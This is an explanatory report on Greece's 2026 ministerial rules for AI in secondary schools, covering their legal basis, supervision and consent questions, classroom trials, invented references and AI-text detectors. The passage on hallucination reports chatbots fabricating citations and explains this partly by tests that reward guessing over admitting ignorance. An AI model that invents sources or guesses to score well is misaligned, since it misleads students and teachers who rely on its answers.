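# Greece's 2026 rules for the use of AI in schools

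## What Greece decided in May 2026, and why then

In May 2026 Greece adopted its first binding rules on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in public secondary schools. Sofia Zacharaki, the minister of education, religious affairs and sports, and Dimitris Papastergiou, the minister of digital governance and artificial intelligence, issued them as joint decision 55909/Δ6. The Government Gazette, the state's official journal, published the decision in issue B 2639 on 12 May. The decision's title refers to both the use of AI systems in teaching and the protection of personal data, as translated by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training.

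On 11 May Zacharaki described the rules to the other EU education ministers at a Council meeting in Brussels. To Manifesto, a Greek news site, quotes her describing a decision that "we are issuing jointly" with the other ministry. The present tense was accurate, because the Gazette published the text a day later and under Greek law a regulatory act does not exist until it is published. The two ministries then put out a summary, which Proto Thema's *Greece introduces, for the first time, a comprehensive framework* (2026) carried in English on 13 May and Orthodoxia News Agency's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα σχολεία* (2026) carried in Greek on 14 May. Much of the later press coverage follows that summary almost line by line.

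### What a joint ministerial decision is

A joint ministerial decision (*koini ypourgiki apofasi*, or KYA) is delegated legislation. A clause in a statute authorizes certain ministers to write rules on a matter, within set limits. Article 43 of the Greek Constitution allows parliament to delegate to ministers only fairly specific, local, technical or detailed matters. Broader delegated rules require a presidential decree.

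A ministerial decision therefore ranks below both statutes and presidential decrees. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, can annul a decision that goes beyond the clause authorising it. Ministers can issue, amend or replace a KYA without a vote in parliament, so they can introduce or reverse one quickly.

Ministerial decisions like this one open by citing the legal provisions they rely on. For example, *Καθορισμός θεμάτων σχετικά με τη διαχείριση των πληροφοριών* (2026), a February decision on the Greek schools' information system, myschool, begins with article 207 of Law 4610/2019 and later cites the EU's data protection regulation. It was published in the same series of the Government Gazette as the AI decision. The ministries' summary of the AI decision does not name the statute that authorises it. This matters because the authorising clause determines what the two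 ministers could decide without parliament.

A KYA can impose strict rules on schools despite its low legal rank. *Απάντηση στην Ερώτηση με αριθμ. πρωτ. 3900/16-3-2026* (2026), the education ministry's reply to a question from members of parliament, quotes a 2024 KYA on the running of secondary schools. It forbids students to use or visibly carry a mobile phone, or any other device that processes image and sound, anywhere on school grounds, except for medical apps with a doctor's certificate. A head teacher who learns of a breach suspends the student for a day. Filming classmates or teachers can bring a suspension of up to five days, and if the images involve other people's sensitive data, the teachers' assembly must move the student to another school.

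Under the phone ban, as the ministry quotes it, students cannot lawfully open a chatbot on their own phones at school, so classroom use of AI would have to run on equipment that the school or the teacher provides.

### Secondary schools only

According to Cedefop, the decision applies to all public secondary schools and to both face-to-face and distance teaching. It therefore covers students from about 12 to 18, including those in public vocational schools. Greek children attend primary school (*dimotiko*) from about six to 12, then lower secondary school (*gymnasio*) for three years, when compulsory education ends. Upper secondary school (*lykeio*) lasts another three years and is either general or vocational. Its final-year students can sit the Panhellenic exams, the national competition for university places.

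The rules cover secondary schools but not primary schools. This limit appears in Cedefop's account and in what Zacharaki told the other ministers in Brussels. On Cedefop's wording, the rules don't cover private schools either. Someone who read only the headlines would expect broader rules, because most headlines say just "schools". The ministries' own summary also says "schools" and "every school unit" without adding "secondary".

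The ministry often regulates primary and secondary schools separately. The joint decision of 2024 covers phones in secondary schools, while primary schools follow a circular of September 2025, an instruction from the ministry to its own services. The circular is also milder, as the head teacher keeps the device until lessons end and informs the parents.

The decision covers only secondary schools, so it gives primary teachers no rule on AI. Μαντενιώτης (2026), in *Πώς η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη μπήκε στα σχολεία* ("How artificial intelligence got into the schools"), reported on the decision for the daily *Efimerida ton Syntakton* in July and asked teachers what they were seeing in class. The first two teachers quoted work in primary schools. Maria, who is 34 and works in East Attica, had found exercises that pupils had answered with AI, and thought children of that age simply copy the result. An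 indignant pupil told Vasilis, 32, from the northern suburbs of Athens, that a classmate in the fourth year had made a history presentation with AI. The boy had reworked the result himself, and Vasilis let it pass. The EU's data protection law does bind both teachers' schools, since it doesn't distinguish between levels of education.

### The rules

The ministries' summary contains the following rules:

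- Use of AI is optional for students and teachers. It serves only to support learning, always takes place under a teacher's supervision, and has no effect on assessment or on anyone's standing as a student or employee.
- AI may not produce a student's assignment entirely or to a significant extent.
- Students may not use AI in written exams and tests unless the teacher has expressly provided for controlled use.
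- Nobody may leave the assessment of a student or a teacher wholly to an automated system.
- The decision bans deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound of real people) made or spread without consent, invented references and sources, and the unauthorised development or use of AI applications.
- Nobody may build profiles of students or teachers, process data on their personality or behaviour, or enter names, photographs, voice samples, grades, health data or anything else that could identify them.
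- Before any AI system goes into use, there must be a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people whose data the system would handle. Further safeguards include removing names or replacing them with codes, keeping logs, human oversight, regular risk assessments and international security standards.
- Users reach AI systems through the state's school network, where it supports them, with a secure login.
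- Each school has an AI-use coordinator, a teacher who monitors how colleagues and students use the tools and answers questions on safety and data protection. It also holds at least one information event a year for students and parents. Teachers receive training that a public institute has approved.

The rules ban AI in exams by default, but a teacher can allow controlled use for a particular test. Short versions of this list tend to leave out such qualifiers. To Manifesto announces a "prohibition of AI use during exams" near the top of its report on the publication and mentions the teacher's power to allow it only much further down.

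Carassava's *Digital Guardrails*, an English-language article for the news site iefimerida, mentions the exam exception but makes two other rules stricter than they are. It states that AI systems may not grade students, while the ministries rule out only *fully automated* assessment. It also states that all approved applications will run through the school network, omitting the ministries' qualifier "where supported". Both Carassava and Μαντενιώτης make the rule on assignments looser, writing that AI may not produce the whole of an assignment and leaving out "or to a significant extent". Under their version, a student could write the introduction and have a chatbot write the rest, which the ministries' rule forbids. To Manifesto's English text also mistranslates *anilikon* (minors) in the Greek summary, describing the framework as protecting the privacy of adults.

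### The technology, the EU laws and the Greek bodies

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. These models can write fluently on almost any school subject, but they can also invent a plausible book title or court case, because a likely continuation isn't always true. The rule on invented sources addresses this problem, and would have looked odd in a code of conduct written ten years ago. A student can break the rule unintentionally by pasting in a bibliography without checking it.

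The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data, which it defines as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A remark about the only student in a class who uses a wheelchair is therefore personal data even if the teacher leaves out the name. Anyone who handles personal data must have a legal ground and a specific purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Health data and a few other kinds get extra protection. The regulation dates from 2016 and has applied since May 2018, so Greek schools had duties towards their students' data long before the ministers wrote about AI.

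The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how people use them. It bans some uses, including inferring students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other uses as high-risk and places strict duties on those who supply or deploy the systems. In education, high-risk uses include evaluating learning outcomes, deciding admissions and monitoring tests for cheating. Most everyday uses, such as asking a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, fall into neither group.

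Both EU laws apply directly in Greece and take precedence over a ministerial decision. The ministers could add restrictions for schools or spell out who does what, but could not permit a use that either law forbids. Cedefop describes the decision as aligned with both.

The Panhellenic School Network, one of two Greek institutions with tasks under the rules, gives schools internet access, user accounts and online services. According to the education ministry's reply to parliament, the services include live online lessons, video conferences, blogs and platforms on which teachers post material and exercises. The ministry specifically mentions students on islands and in remote villages as depending on them. The accounts matter most for the AI rules because schools can use logins to control who has access.

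The Institute of Educational Policy (IEP) is the public body that advises the ministry on curricula, teaching materials and training. It also sets the educational standards that outside organisations must meet before schools can run their programmes. Under the AI decision, it approves the teacher training, so a software company could not introduce its own course in schools without the IEP's approval.

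### Why 2026

The ministers gave protection as their main reason, and in the summary they list the dangers as misinformation, algorithmic distortions, harmful content and abuse of the technology. To Manifesto quotes Zacharaki as saying in Brussels that Greece wants AI in education, "but with rules, responsibility and always under the supervision of teachers". None of this explains the timing, since students had already had access to chatbots for more than three years.

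It is hard to establish how many Greek students use AI tools. The most prominent figure comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους*, in the Cypriot newspaper Πολίτης (2026), reports that Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a conference in July that 84% of young people in Greece use AI tools, the highest share in Europe. The article does not identify who measured this, the age group, or how often a person had to use AI to count. OpenAI sells its product and works with the Greek government, so it benefits from the impression that young people have already chosen to use AI.

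The 84% figure may well come from a sound survey, but it covers "young people", a group that could include university students and people in work and could leave out the 12-year-olds of the gymnasio. It also doesn't measure how many use a chatbot for homework, which is what a school would need to know. Μαντενιώτης writes that most teachers know students use AI widely in their assignments. This is a reporter's impression, though it agrees with what the two primary teachers describe. It seems safe to say that use was common by the spring of 2026, but not to give a percentage for secondary students.

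The state's own commitments probably explain the timing better. By May 2026, ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for educational institutions, had been on trial in Greek secondary schools since the previous September. The government was also using money from the EU-backed recovery fund to build AI into teaching material. *2η Τροποποίηση Απόφασης Ένταξης του Έργου* (2025), a funding decision from the Ministry of National Economy and Finance, concerns a project to turn curricula and school content into interactive digital environments with built-in AI. A ministry can leave students' use of AI at home to parents and individual teachers, but once it brings the tools into the classroom itself, it has to settle who may use them and with what data.

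On 16 April the ministry replied to parliament on students' exposure to screens and digital platforms. It wrote several pages on curricula, phones and online safety, but only one sentence on AI in education, stating that the IEP had taken a series of actions to support teachers and students. The Gazette published the decision less than four weeks later.

The EU provided deadlines and an occasion for the decision. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. As adopted, the Act set August 2026 as the date for most of its other provisions, including the duties on high-risk systems in education, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties. A Greek decision in May would be in place before both the next school year and the Act's main date. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial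 intelligence and data* (2026), a revised edition of its advice to educators, came out the same year.

At the 11 May meeting, the ministers also approved conclusions on teachers in the era of AI, according to EPR's *Council of the EU Calls for Increased AI literacy of Teachers*. They asked member states to give teachers the skills and support to use AI and to teach about it. Council conclusions are political commitments and generally aren't binding, as the IEP had explained in the document that the ministry forwarded to parliament in April. Zacharaki told the same meeting that Greece was about to have binding rules, and presented the country as one of the first in the EU to do so.

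Domestic politics also favoured the decision. In Brussels, Zacharaki presented it alongside the government's other measures for children online: the Kids Wallet, a parental control tool introduced in May 2025, and a ban on social media for children under 15 from 1 January 2027. The AI decision is more permissive than the social media ban. From 2027, a 13-year-old in the second year of gymnasio cannot have a social media account but can use an AI system in class if a teacher supervises.

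## Optional use under a teacher's supervision

A 13-year-old may use an AI system in a Greek classroom only if three conditions are all met. The use must support learning without replacing the student's own effort, both the student and the teacher must take part voluntarily, and a teacher must supervise.

### What the conditions require

The ministries write in their summary that AI serves exclusively to support learning and does not replace students' personal effort. Whether a program meets this condition depends on what the student uses it for. A student who can't see why a minus times a minus makes a plus might ask a chatbot to explain, and then work through ten exercises alone. Another might paste in the exercises and copy the answers. Cedefop describes the aim as students remaining "active creators of knowledge". A teacher would find it hard to check whether this aim is met, because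 she would have to know what the student did before and after asking the chatbot.

Use is voluntary, so students and teachers may decline. Without the rule that AI use has no effect on marks or on anyone's standing, they would not have a real choice. A student can refuse to use AI but can't insist on using it, because supervised use requires a teacher who has also agreed. If a maths teacher doesn't want AI in her lessons, her students can't use it there, even if other teachers allow it in theirs.

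The ministries write that supervision applies "always", but they don't explain in the summary what counts as supervising. It could mean being in the room, watching the screen or reading the conversation afterwards, which require very different amounts of work from a teacher.

### A student who declines

Suppose a history teacher asks 25 students to question a chatbot about the causes of the Peloponnesian War, and one 14-year-old doesn't want to. She can refuse, and the teacher can't lower her mark for refusing. But if the class has a short test on the same causes that Friday, her classmates will have had an hour of practice that she hasn't.

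On a narrow reading, the rule only forbids the teacher from penalizing a student for refusing to use the AI tool. On a broader reading, the student's marks must not suffer from the missed practice either, so the teacher must offer another way to cover the same material, such as a textbook chapter and a set of questions. The broader reading fits the word "voluntary" better, since a student who has to choose between using the tool and getting lower marks is hardly free to refuse. But it also requires the teacher to prepare part of the lesson twice, so some teachers will probably find it simpler to leave AI out.

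Keeping AI use optional is harder in group work. If three of four students use a chatbot to prepare a presentation, the fourth can decline to use it and still end up presenting a slide it wrote. The rule can reasonably protect her from having to use AI, but not from her classmates' use of it, unless the teacher lets her work alone or puts her in a group that has also declined.

Even with a good alternative, a student may go along because everyone else does. *Right to Privacy and Data Protection*, from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU), warns that children don't choose to be at school, so any consent they give there to the handling of their data may not be freely given. A school would therefore be unwise to treat a student's "yes" to a chatbot as consent under data protection law. The Greek rule lets students refuse, but the school still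 needs a sound legal ground for handling the data of those who accept.

In the summary, the ministries mention parents only as the audience for a yearly information event and don't mention parental permission. It is unclear what a teacher should do if a 12-year-old wants to take part but their parents object.

Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Kelly Clancy, a mother in Brooklyn, joined other parents in demanding a moratorium on AI in New York City's classrooms. Her son had come home from fourth grade and told her that his class was phasing out physical books in favour of reading assessments run by AI. In Greece, a gymnasio student could decline such a program and ask for the book, but a child of her son's age could not rely on the option to refuse, because he would still be in primary school.

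### A teacher under pressure from the head

The *Σύντομος οδηγός λειτουργίας σχολικής μονάδας* ("Short guide to running a school unit") reproduces the rules on the head teacher's duties, which make the head responsible for pedagogy as well as administration. The head guides and helps teachers, especially the younger ones, takes educational initiatives and has to set an example. So a head who is keen on AI can organise a demonstration, pair a hesitant teacher with an experienced colleague, or ask the teacher to reconsider. The head can't order the teacher to use a chatbot with a class, or hold a refusal against them.

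According to Cedefop, the ministry has clarified that the use of AI has no link with teacher evaluation. But Greek heads take part in evaluating their teachers, and a head could write that a young teacher "shows little interest in new methods" without mentioning AI. A teacher who could show that the remark referred to AI would have a good objection, but most would struggle to show it. Pressure to use AI is also likely to be stronger in a school that has already joined a programme such as the ChatGPT Edu trial, because a teacher who declines there lets down colleagues as well as the head.

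If using AI has no effect on a teacher's standing, the head teacher can't give credit for it either, which may disappoint the enthusiasts who put in the most hours.

### Homework at eleven at night

The more individually students use a chatbot, the less of that use a teacher can supervise. A teacher who runs one chatbot on the projector sees every question and answer. If 25 students each hold their own conversation, she can walk around but will see only a fraction of the exchanges. In distance lessons, which the rules also cover, she may see students' faces but not their screens. This is awkward for the ministers because individual help is a large part of a chatbot's appeal in schools.

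A 15-year-old might use a personal account on a free chatbot for physics homework, with no teacher supervising. If "always" covers any use of AI for schoolwork, he breaks the rules even by asking for a basic definition. The supervision rule more plausibly covers only activities that a teacher or the school organises. The decision's title, in Cedefop's translation, refers to the use of AI "during the educational process", though one could argue that homework is part of that process. The limit on AI-written assignments does apply to what he hands in, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise him while he works.

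If a teacher tells the class to use AI at home, she has organised the activity and the supervision rule should apply. She could write the prompt, ask students to hand in the whole conversation with their answer, and read a few of the conversations the next day. The ministries don't say in the summary whether reading a conversation the next day counts as supervision, and if it doesn't, teachers can't set homework that uses AI.

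Students can't use their phones at school, so most of their AI use probably takes place at home, where the supervision rule doesn't apply.

### The ministers' case and the teachers' worries

The ministers want AI to support learning, not to replace personal effort, critical thinking or the teacher. They ask teachers to guide students towards creative, responsible and critical use. In a July interview with iefimerida, Zacharaki made the point that AI is in the schools but does not replace the teacher (Πούλος, 2026, *Η υπουργός Παιδείας Σοφία Ζαχαράκη στο iefimerida*). A practical argument for this approach is that students already have the tools, and a school that keeps AI out of lessons leaves them to work out how to use it by themselves.

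The government also hopes for more individual teaching. TyposThes (2026), in *Ψηφιακό Φροντιστήριο* ("Digital tutoring school"), reported on 5 December that the state's online tutoring service will offer live lessons to students in the first two years of lykeio from September 2027, and personalised learning with a system called EduAI.

Teachers describe much the same danger as the ministers do, but are less confident that a rule will deal with it. Maria, the primary teacher who had found AI-made answers in her pupils' exercises, told Μαντενιώτης that she talks to them about it and looks with them for proper ways to use the tool. Vasilis, the other primary teacher, said that when teachers demonstrate AI in class, the pupils often end up giving them tips and creative ideas. "Supervision" does not describe that situation well. The newspaper called AI optional for teachers and unavoidable for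 students in its standfirst, which is a fair description outside lessons.

Others in Greece have expressed the worry more broadly. Σκουλούδης (2026), in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και παιδιά* ("Artificial intelligence and children"), interviewed a teacher, a child psychologist and a mother for the news site Newsbomb, and introduced AI as a technology that can support learning but can also replace effort, judgement and human contact. In November the same reporter interviewed an educator about the traps of ready-made answers, under the headline *«Γιατί να προσπαθήσω, αφού υπάρχει η AI;»* ("Why should I try, when there's AI?"). A teacher's supervision does not in itself motivate a student who sees no point in learning to write a summary.

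Alivizos Sofos, a professor at the University of the Aegean, doubts that "tool" is the right word for AI. In a talk that the primary teachers' federation published in May, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στο σχολείο* ("Artificial intelligence at school"), Sofos asked what changes when AI is also a cultural artefact and an environment that produces text, knowledge and feedback. If Sofos is right, supervision involves more than checking how a student uses a program, because the student is also getting used to a different source of explanation and approval.

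Skai (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα σχολεία: Σύμμαχος ή απειλή για τη μάθηση;* ("Ally or threat to learning?"), connects teachers' concerns with research by the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA tests. That research links the use of tools like ChatGPT to lower performance and weaker skills. The link doesn't establish that the tools cause these problems, since students who are already struggling may use chatbots most. Experiments can test this better because researchers randomly assign who gets the tool.

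### The reasoning, step by step

The ministers don't set their case out as an argument, but it seems to rest on three premises:

1. Students learn through their own effort.
2. A chatbot without guidance takes much of that effort away.
3. A teacher's supervision, or a tool designed to hold back answers, restores it.

Even if all of these are true, they show only that supervised AI does no harm, and a ban would achieve that more easily. The ministers can justify bringing AI into lessons only if it also teaches students something that ordinary lessons don't, or teaches the same material better.

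Psychologists have good evidence that effort matters for learning. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 American undergraduates read short passages. The students then either reread a passage, which was the easier method, or tried to write down what they remembered of it, with no feedback. Five minutes later, they recalled 81% of the ideas in a passage they had reread and 75% of those in one they had tried to remember. A week later the order had reversed, and they recalled 56% of the passage they had tried to remember and 42% of the one they had reread.

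But more effort doesn't always lead to more learning. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) found that beginners who studied solved problems then did similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes than beginners who had worked through the exercises themselves. So a chatbot that shows a full solution doesn't necessarily replace learning. A student who has never seen a quadratic equation may need a worked solution, provided she then solves a similar equation herself.

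### What happened in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on unguided use. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, in grades 9 to 11 (roughly the ages of the Greek lykeio), took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they sat a short exam without any help.

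The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The rest had a tutor version of the same model, with hidden instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. For each exercise, those instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

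During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, or about one and a half times the textbook score, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

Many students asked the plain chatbot for the answer, which is roughly what critics of AI homework expect. The researchers chose at random which classes got it, so the loss can't be due to weaker students choosing to use chatbots. The sessions took place at school, in scheduled time, after a teacher had introduced the topic. A Greek school that took supervision to mean only having an adult in the room could probably get the same result.

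The tutor's results are mixed. Good design prevented the harm, which supports the idea that students can use a tool and still put in effort themselves. But their very large gains in practice led to no detectable gain in the exam, so the tutor showed no lasting benefit over a textbook.

Students in the plain-chatbot group didn't realize they had learned less. This matters for voluntary use, because a student who chooses to rely on a chatbot may never see a reason to stop.

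The plain chatbot in the experiment got only about half of the exercises right, while the chatbots of late 2026 rarely get a school exercise wrong. Fewer students would now learn a wrong method, but those who copy would also get more exercises right, and students who trust the answers have even less reason to check them.

### A human tutor checking every reply

One small trial has tested supervision in its most literal form, with a human tutor reading every AI message before the student saw it. Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran the trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). The AI drafted replies to students who were stuck in maths, and the tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts with no change or almost none. Students who had this help solved 66% of the first problems on the next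 topic, compared with 61% for students who had chatted with a human tutor alone. The trial was exploratory, Google had a product at stake, and a teacher with 25 students cannot supervise this closely.

The experiments support the ministers' first two premises fairly well. Supervision or design restores effort in some arrangements but not in others, depending mostly on what the teacher and the tool do. The experiments provide less evidence that AI adds anything to ordinary teaching, since the Turkish tutor brought no gain in the exam and a human checked every reply from the British one. The Council of Europe notes in a policy brief that most AI systems used in education are untested at scale, so a Greek school is likely to be choosing a product that nobody has put through a trial like these.

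### What carries over to Greek classrooms

The Turkish experiment applies best to Greek schools. The students were of lykeio age, they were doing ordinary school maths, and Turkey, like Greece, selects university students through national exams taken without a chatbot. But the experiment lasted only four sessions, so it doesn't show whether students would learn to use the plain chatbot more sensibly over a year or come to depend on it more.

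The usefulness of an AI tutor will also depend on the help students already have. Many Greek lykeio students go to a *frontistirio*, a private tutoring school, in the afternoon or evening, where an AI tutor would compete with a paid human one. It could matter more to families who can't afford the fees, and the state's tutoring service could reach them.

Most of this evidence also comes from mathematics, where exercises have a right answer that a tutor can withhold. The Greek rules cover every subject, and it is much less clear what a hint-only chatbot would withhold from a student writing an essay on Antigone.

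In Greece, Κωνσταντάκος, Γιαννίση, Βαγγελάτος and colleagues worked with gymnasio students to study how effective a chatbot is in maths when it takes on a teaching role, in *Ορθές Προτροπές για ορθά αποτελέσματα* ("Right prompts for right results"). This approach resembles the Turkish tutor but is easier to set up, because a teacher can write the role into a prompt without building new software. However, the Turkish tutor also had a solution and a list of likely mistakes for every exercise, which somebody would have to prepare.

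The current rules would allow a maths teacher to use the helpful parts of these trials. She could have students attempt an exercise before opening the chatbot, give them a prompt that asks it for hints, and finish with two or three similar ungraded exercises on paper, with screens off. The paper exercises might take ten minutes and would let her check how much the students had learned without relying on their own impression, since students in Turkey misjudged their learning.

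## Students' own work: assignments and written exams

Under the Greek rules, students may not use AI applications to produce an assignment "entirely or to a significant extent", according to the English version of the ministries' summary published by Proto Thema. They may not use AI tools in written exams, tests or assessments unless the teacher has explicitly authorised their controlled use.

The ministries mention a teacher's permission only for tests. Taken literally, the rules would let a teacher allow chatbots in a test but not allow a chatbot to write most of a homework assignment. This should cause few problems in practice. A teacher can still ask students to have a chatbot write an essay on the poet Cavafy and then find its weaknesses, because the assignment is the criticism, which the students have to write themselves.

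### How much is "a significant extent"?

The ministries don't define the phrase in their summary, and a teacher could read it in two ways. It could refer to how much of the finished text AI wrote, or to whether the student did the work the assignment was meant to make them do. The second reading fits the ministers' aim better, because they want AI not to replace personal effort, and some parts of an essay take more effort than others of the same length.

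Suppose a 16-year-old has to write 500 words on whether social media harms democracy. She asks a chatbot for an outline, gets five headings, drops two and writes every sentence herself. In most subjects this looks acceptable, much like taking the headings from a textbook or an older sibling. But if the teacher has just spent a week on how to plan an argument, the chatbot has done the part the student was supposed to practise.

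Whether the rule applies to translation depends even more on the subject. A student writing about the Marshall Plan might use AI to translate an American article into Greek and then cite it. The AI hasn't produced any part of the assignment, so the rule shouldn't apply, although he ought to say that he read a machine translation. But if his homework is to translate a passage of Thucydides into modern Greek, the AI would produce the entire assignment.

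Whether AI correction of a draft counts as significant depends largely on what the student asks for. A student who asks only for spelling and grammar corrections gets her essay back with perhaps 30 small changes, which are hard to call significant unless the teacher is marking spelling. If she types "make this better", the AI may reword every sentence. That is probably significant in a language class, where the teacher is assessing the writing, but more arguable in biology, where the teacher mostly wants to know if she understands osmosis.

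The hardest case is a student who has a chatbot write the whole essay and then rewrites every line. A teacher who counts words would pass it, because none of the AI's sentences remain. But the claims, the examples and their order came from the chatbot, so on the second reading it produced the assignment to a significant extent. Vasilis, the Athens primary teacher who let a pupil's reworked AI presentation pass, evidently thought that students can learn something by rewriting, and some do. A lykeio teacher could reasonably be stricter, because students that age are supposed to find the arguments as well as phrase them.

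Two teachers in the same school could apply the rule in good faith and still decide all four cases differently. Students would be better off if each teacher said, when setting an assignment, which help she allows. She could also ask students to add a line or two at the end on what they used and for what. Danske Gymnasier (2025), the association of Danish upper secondary schools, proposed going further in a trial for students' major written project. Students would use AI openly while planning and writing, then reflect on that use in the oral exam that follows. A declaration relies on honesty, but unlike a phrase such as "significant extent", it gives honest students a way to protect themselves.

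### Invented references

The ministers separately prohibit producing false bibliographic references or non-existent sources. This ban has no threshold in the summary. A student who writes nine tenths of an essay herself and lets a chatbot supply the bibliography complies with the rule on assignments, but breaks the ban on false references if even one listed book doesn't exist.

References are especially easy for a chatbot to imitate, because they follow a regular pattern of surname, year, title and journal. The facts in a particular reference are much harder to learn. A famous book appears thousands of times in the training text, while an obscure article may appear once, and its title can't be worked out from the pattern of other references. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) describe a second cause. Most of the tests that developers use to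 compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know". Kalai and his colleagues asked three well-known chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and all three gave a wrong one.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and looked up every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, the older model, 55% of the citations were to works that didn't exist. With GPT-4, 18% were, and about a quarter of the citations to real works contained substantial errors.

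Current chatbots can search the web and copy a source's details from a page they find, so wholly invented books are less common. They can still cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. As the ministries summarise it, the ban covers false references and sources that don't exist, so a student who cites a real article for a claim it doesn't support has done poor work but hasn't clearly broken the rule.

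This is probably the easiest of the rules on students' work to apply. A teacher can search for a title in a minute, and if no library, publisher or journal has a record of it, she has solid evidence that the source is invented. It also suggests that the student may have used AI for the rest of the essay, since students rarely invent a convincing journal article by themselves.

### Can software tell?

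For everything except the references, a teacher has to judge where a text came from, and many will be tempted to leave this to a detector, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Early detectors mostly measured how predictable the wording was, since language models tend to choose likely words. Newer ones are AI systems trained on large numbers of human and AI texts.

The early detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. It caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. None of the 14 tools tested in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023) reached 80% accuracy, and the tools did much worse once someone had edited or paraphrased the AI's text.

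AI detectors also wrongly flagged non-native writers more often than native ones. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The non-native writers used a smaller vocabulary and simpler phrases, which made their wording more predictable. Greek students face the same risk when they write for their English class, and a student who arrived from Syria or Pakistan three years ago may well face it whenever she writes in Greek.

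The best detectors have since improved a great deal. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source one on almost 2,000 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts. The best detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on passages of medium length or longer. People who still say that detection is impossible are relying on the 2023 results. But the 2025 test used texts such as news articles, reviews and CVs, and none of these studies tested Greek. A school would want to see results on Greek school essays before using any detector to accuse a student.

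When most students are honest, even a fairly good AI detector will be wrong about a notable share of the essays it flags. If a teacher has 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, and her detector catches 90% of AI-written essays but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag 18 AI essays and 4 of the 80 honest ones. So 4 of the 22 flagged students (18%) did nothing wrong, and 2 students who used AI go undetected.

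A flag is weaker evidence of cheating in a school where few students cheat, because a larger share of the flagged students are innocent. If AI had written only 5 of the 100 essays, the same detector would flag on average 4.5 of those and 4.75 of the 95 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong.

The errors also add up over a year. If each honest essay had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a student who handed in 20 essays would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. But the errors probably cluster, as they did with the TOEFL essays, so most honest students would never be flagged, while a few with a plain, regular style would be flagged repeatedly.

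Even a perfect detector could not establish whether a student broke the Greek rule, which allows some AI help but forbids a significant amount. It could find AI's wording in an essay, but it might flag a student who only had her commas corrected and miss one who took her whole argument from a chatbot and retyped it in her own words. A detector is also an AI application, so a teacher who pastes an essay with the student's name on it into a free online detector breaks the rule on personal data.

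### Can teachers tell?

In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) tested whether teachers could tell secondary students' essays from ChatGPT's. Experienced teachers correctly identified 73% of the students' essays but only 38% of the AI's, and they were more confident than these results justified. If anything, they tended to assume that a student had written the text, which reduces false accusations but lets more AI writing go undetected.

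At the University of Reading in England, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written answers to real take-home psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers didn't know about the experiment. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* reports that 94% of the AI-written answers raised no suspicion, and that the AI-written answers earned higher marks on average than real students' answers.

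People can get better at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed 300 English articles to five people who often used chatbots for their own writing. The five, by majority vote, misjudged only one. They noticed words that chatbots favour, as well as features such as formulaic structure and a lack of originality. So a teacher who uses chatbots often may be much better at this than her colleagues, but that doesn't mean her judgement would convince a parent or a head teacher.

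Unlike the participants in these studies, a Greek teacher knows the student and can compare his essay with what she has seen him write in class. This helps most when a weak writer suddenly hands in polished prose, but it can also mislead her then, because a weak writer who has worked hard for a month looks the same. The sensible next step is to ask him about the essay, as Maria, the primary teacher in East Attica, did with her pupils. If he can explain why he chose his second example and what he left out, the suspicion mostly disappears.

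### Which tests the exam ban covers

The ministries' phrase "written exams, tests and assessments" is broad enough to cover everything from a ten-minute quiz to the end-of-year exams. For some of these, the class teacher sets the questions and conditions, so it makes sense that the teacher can also permit controlled use of AI.

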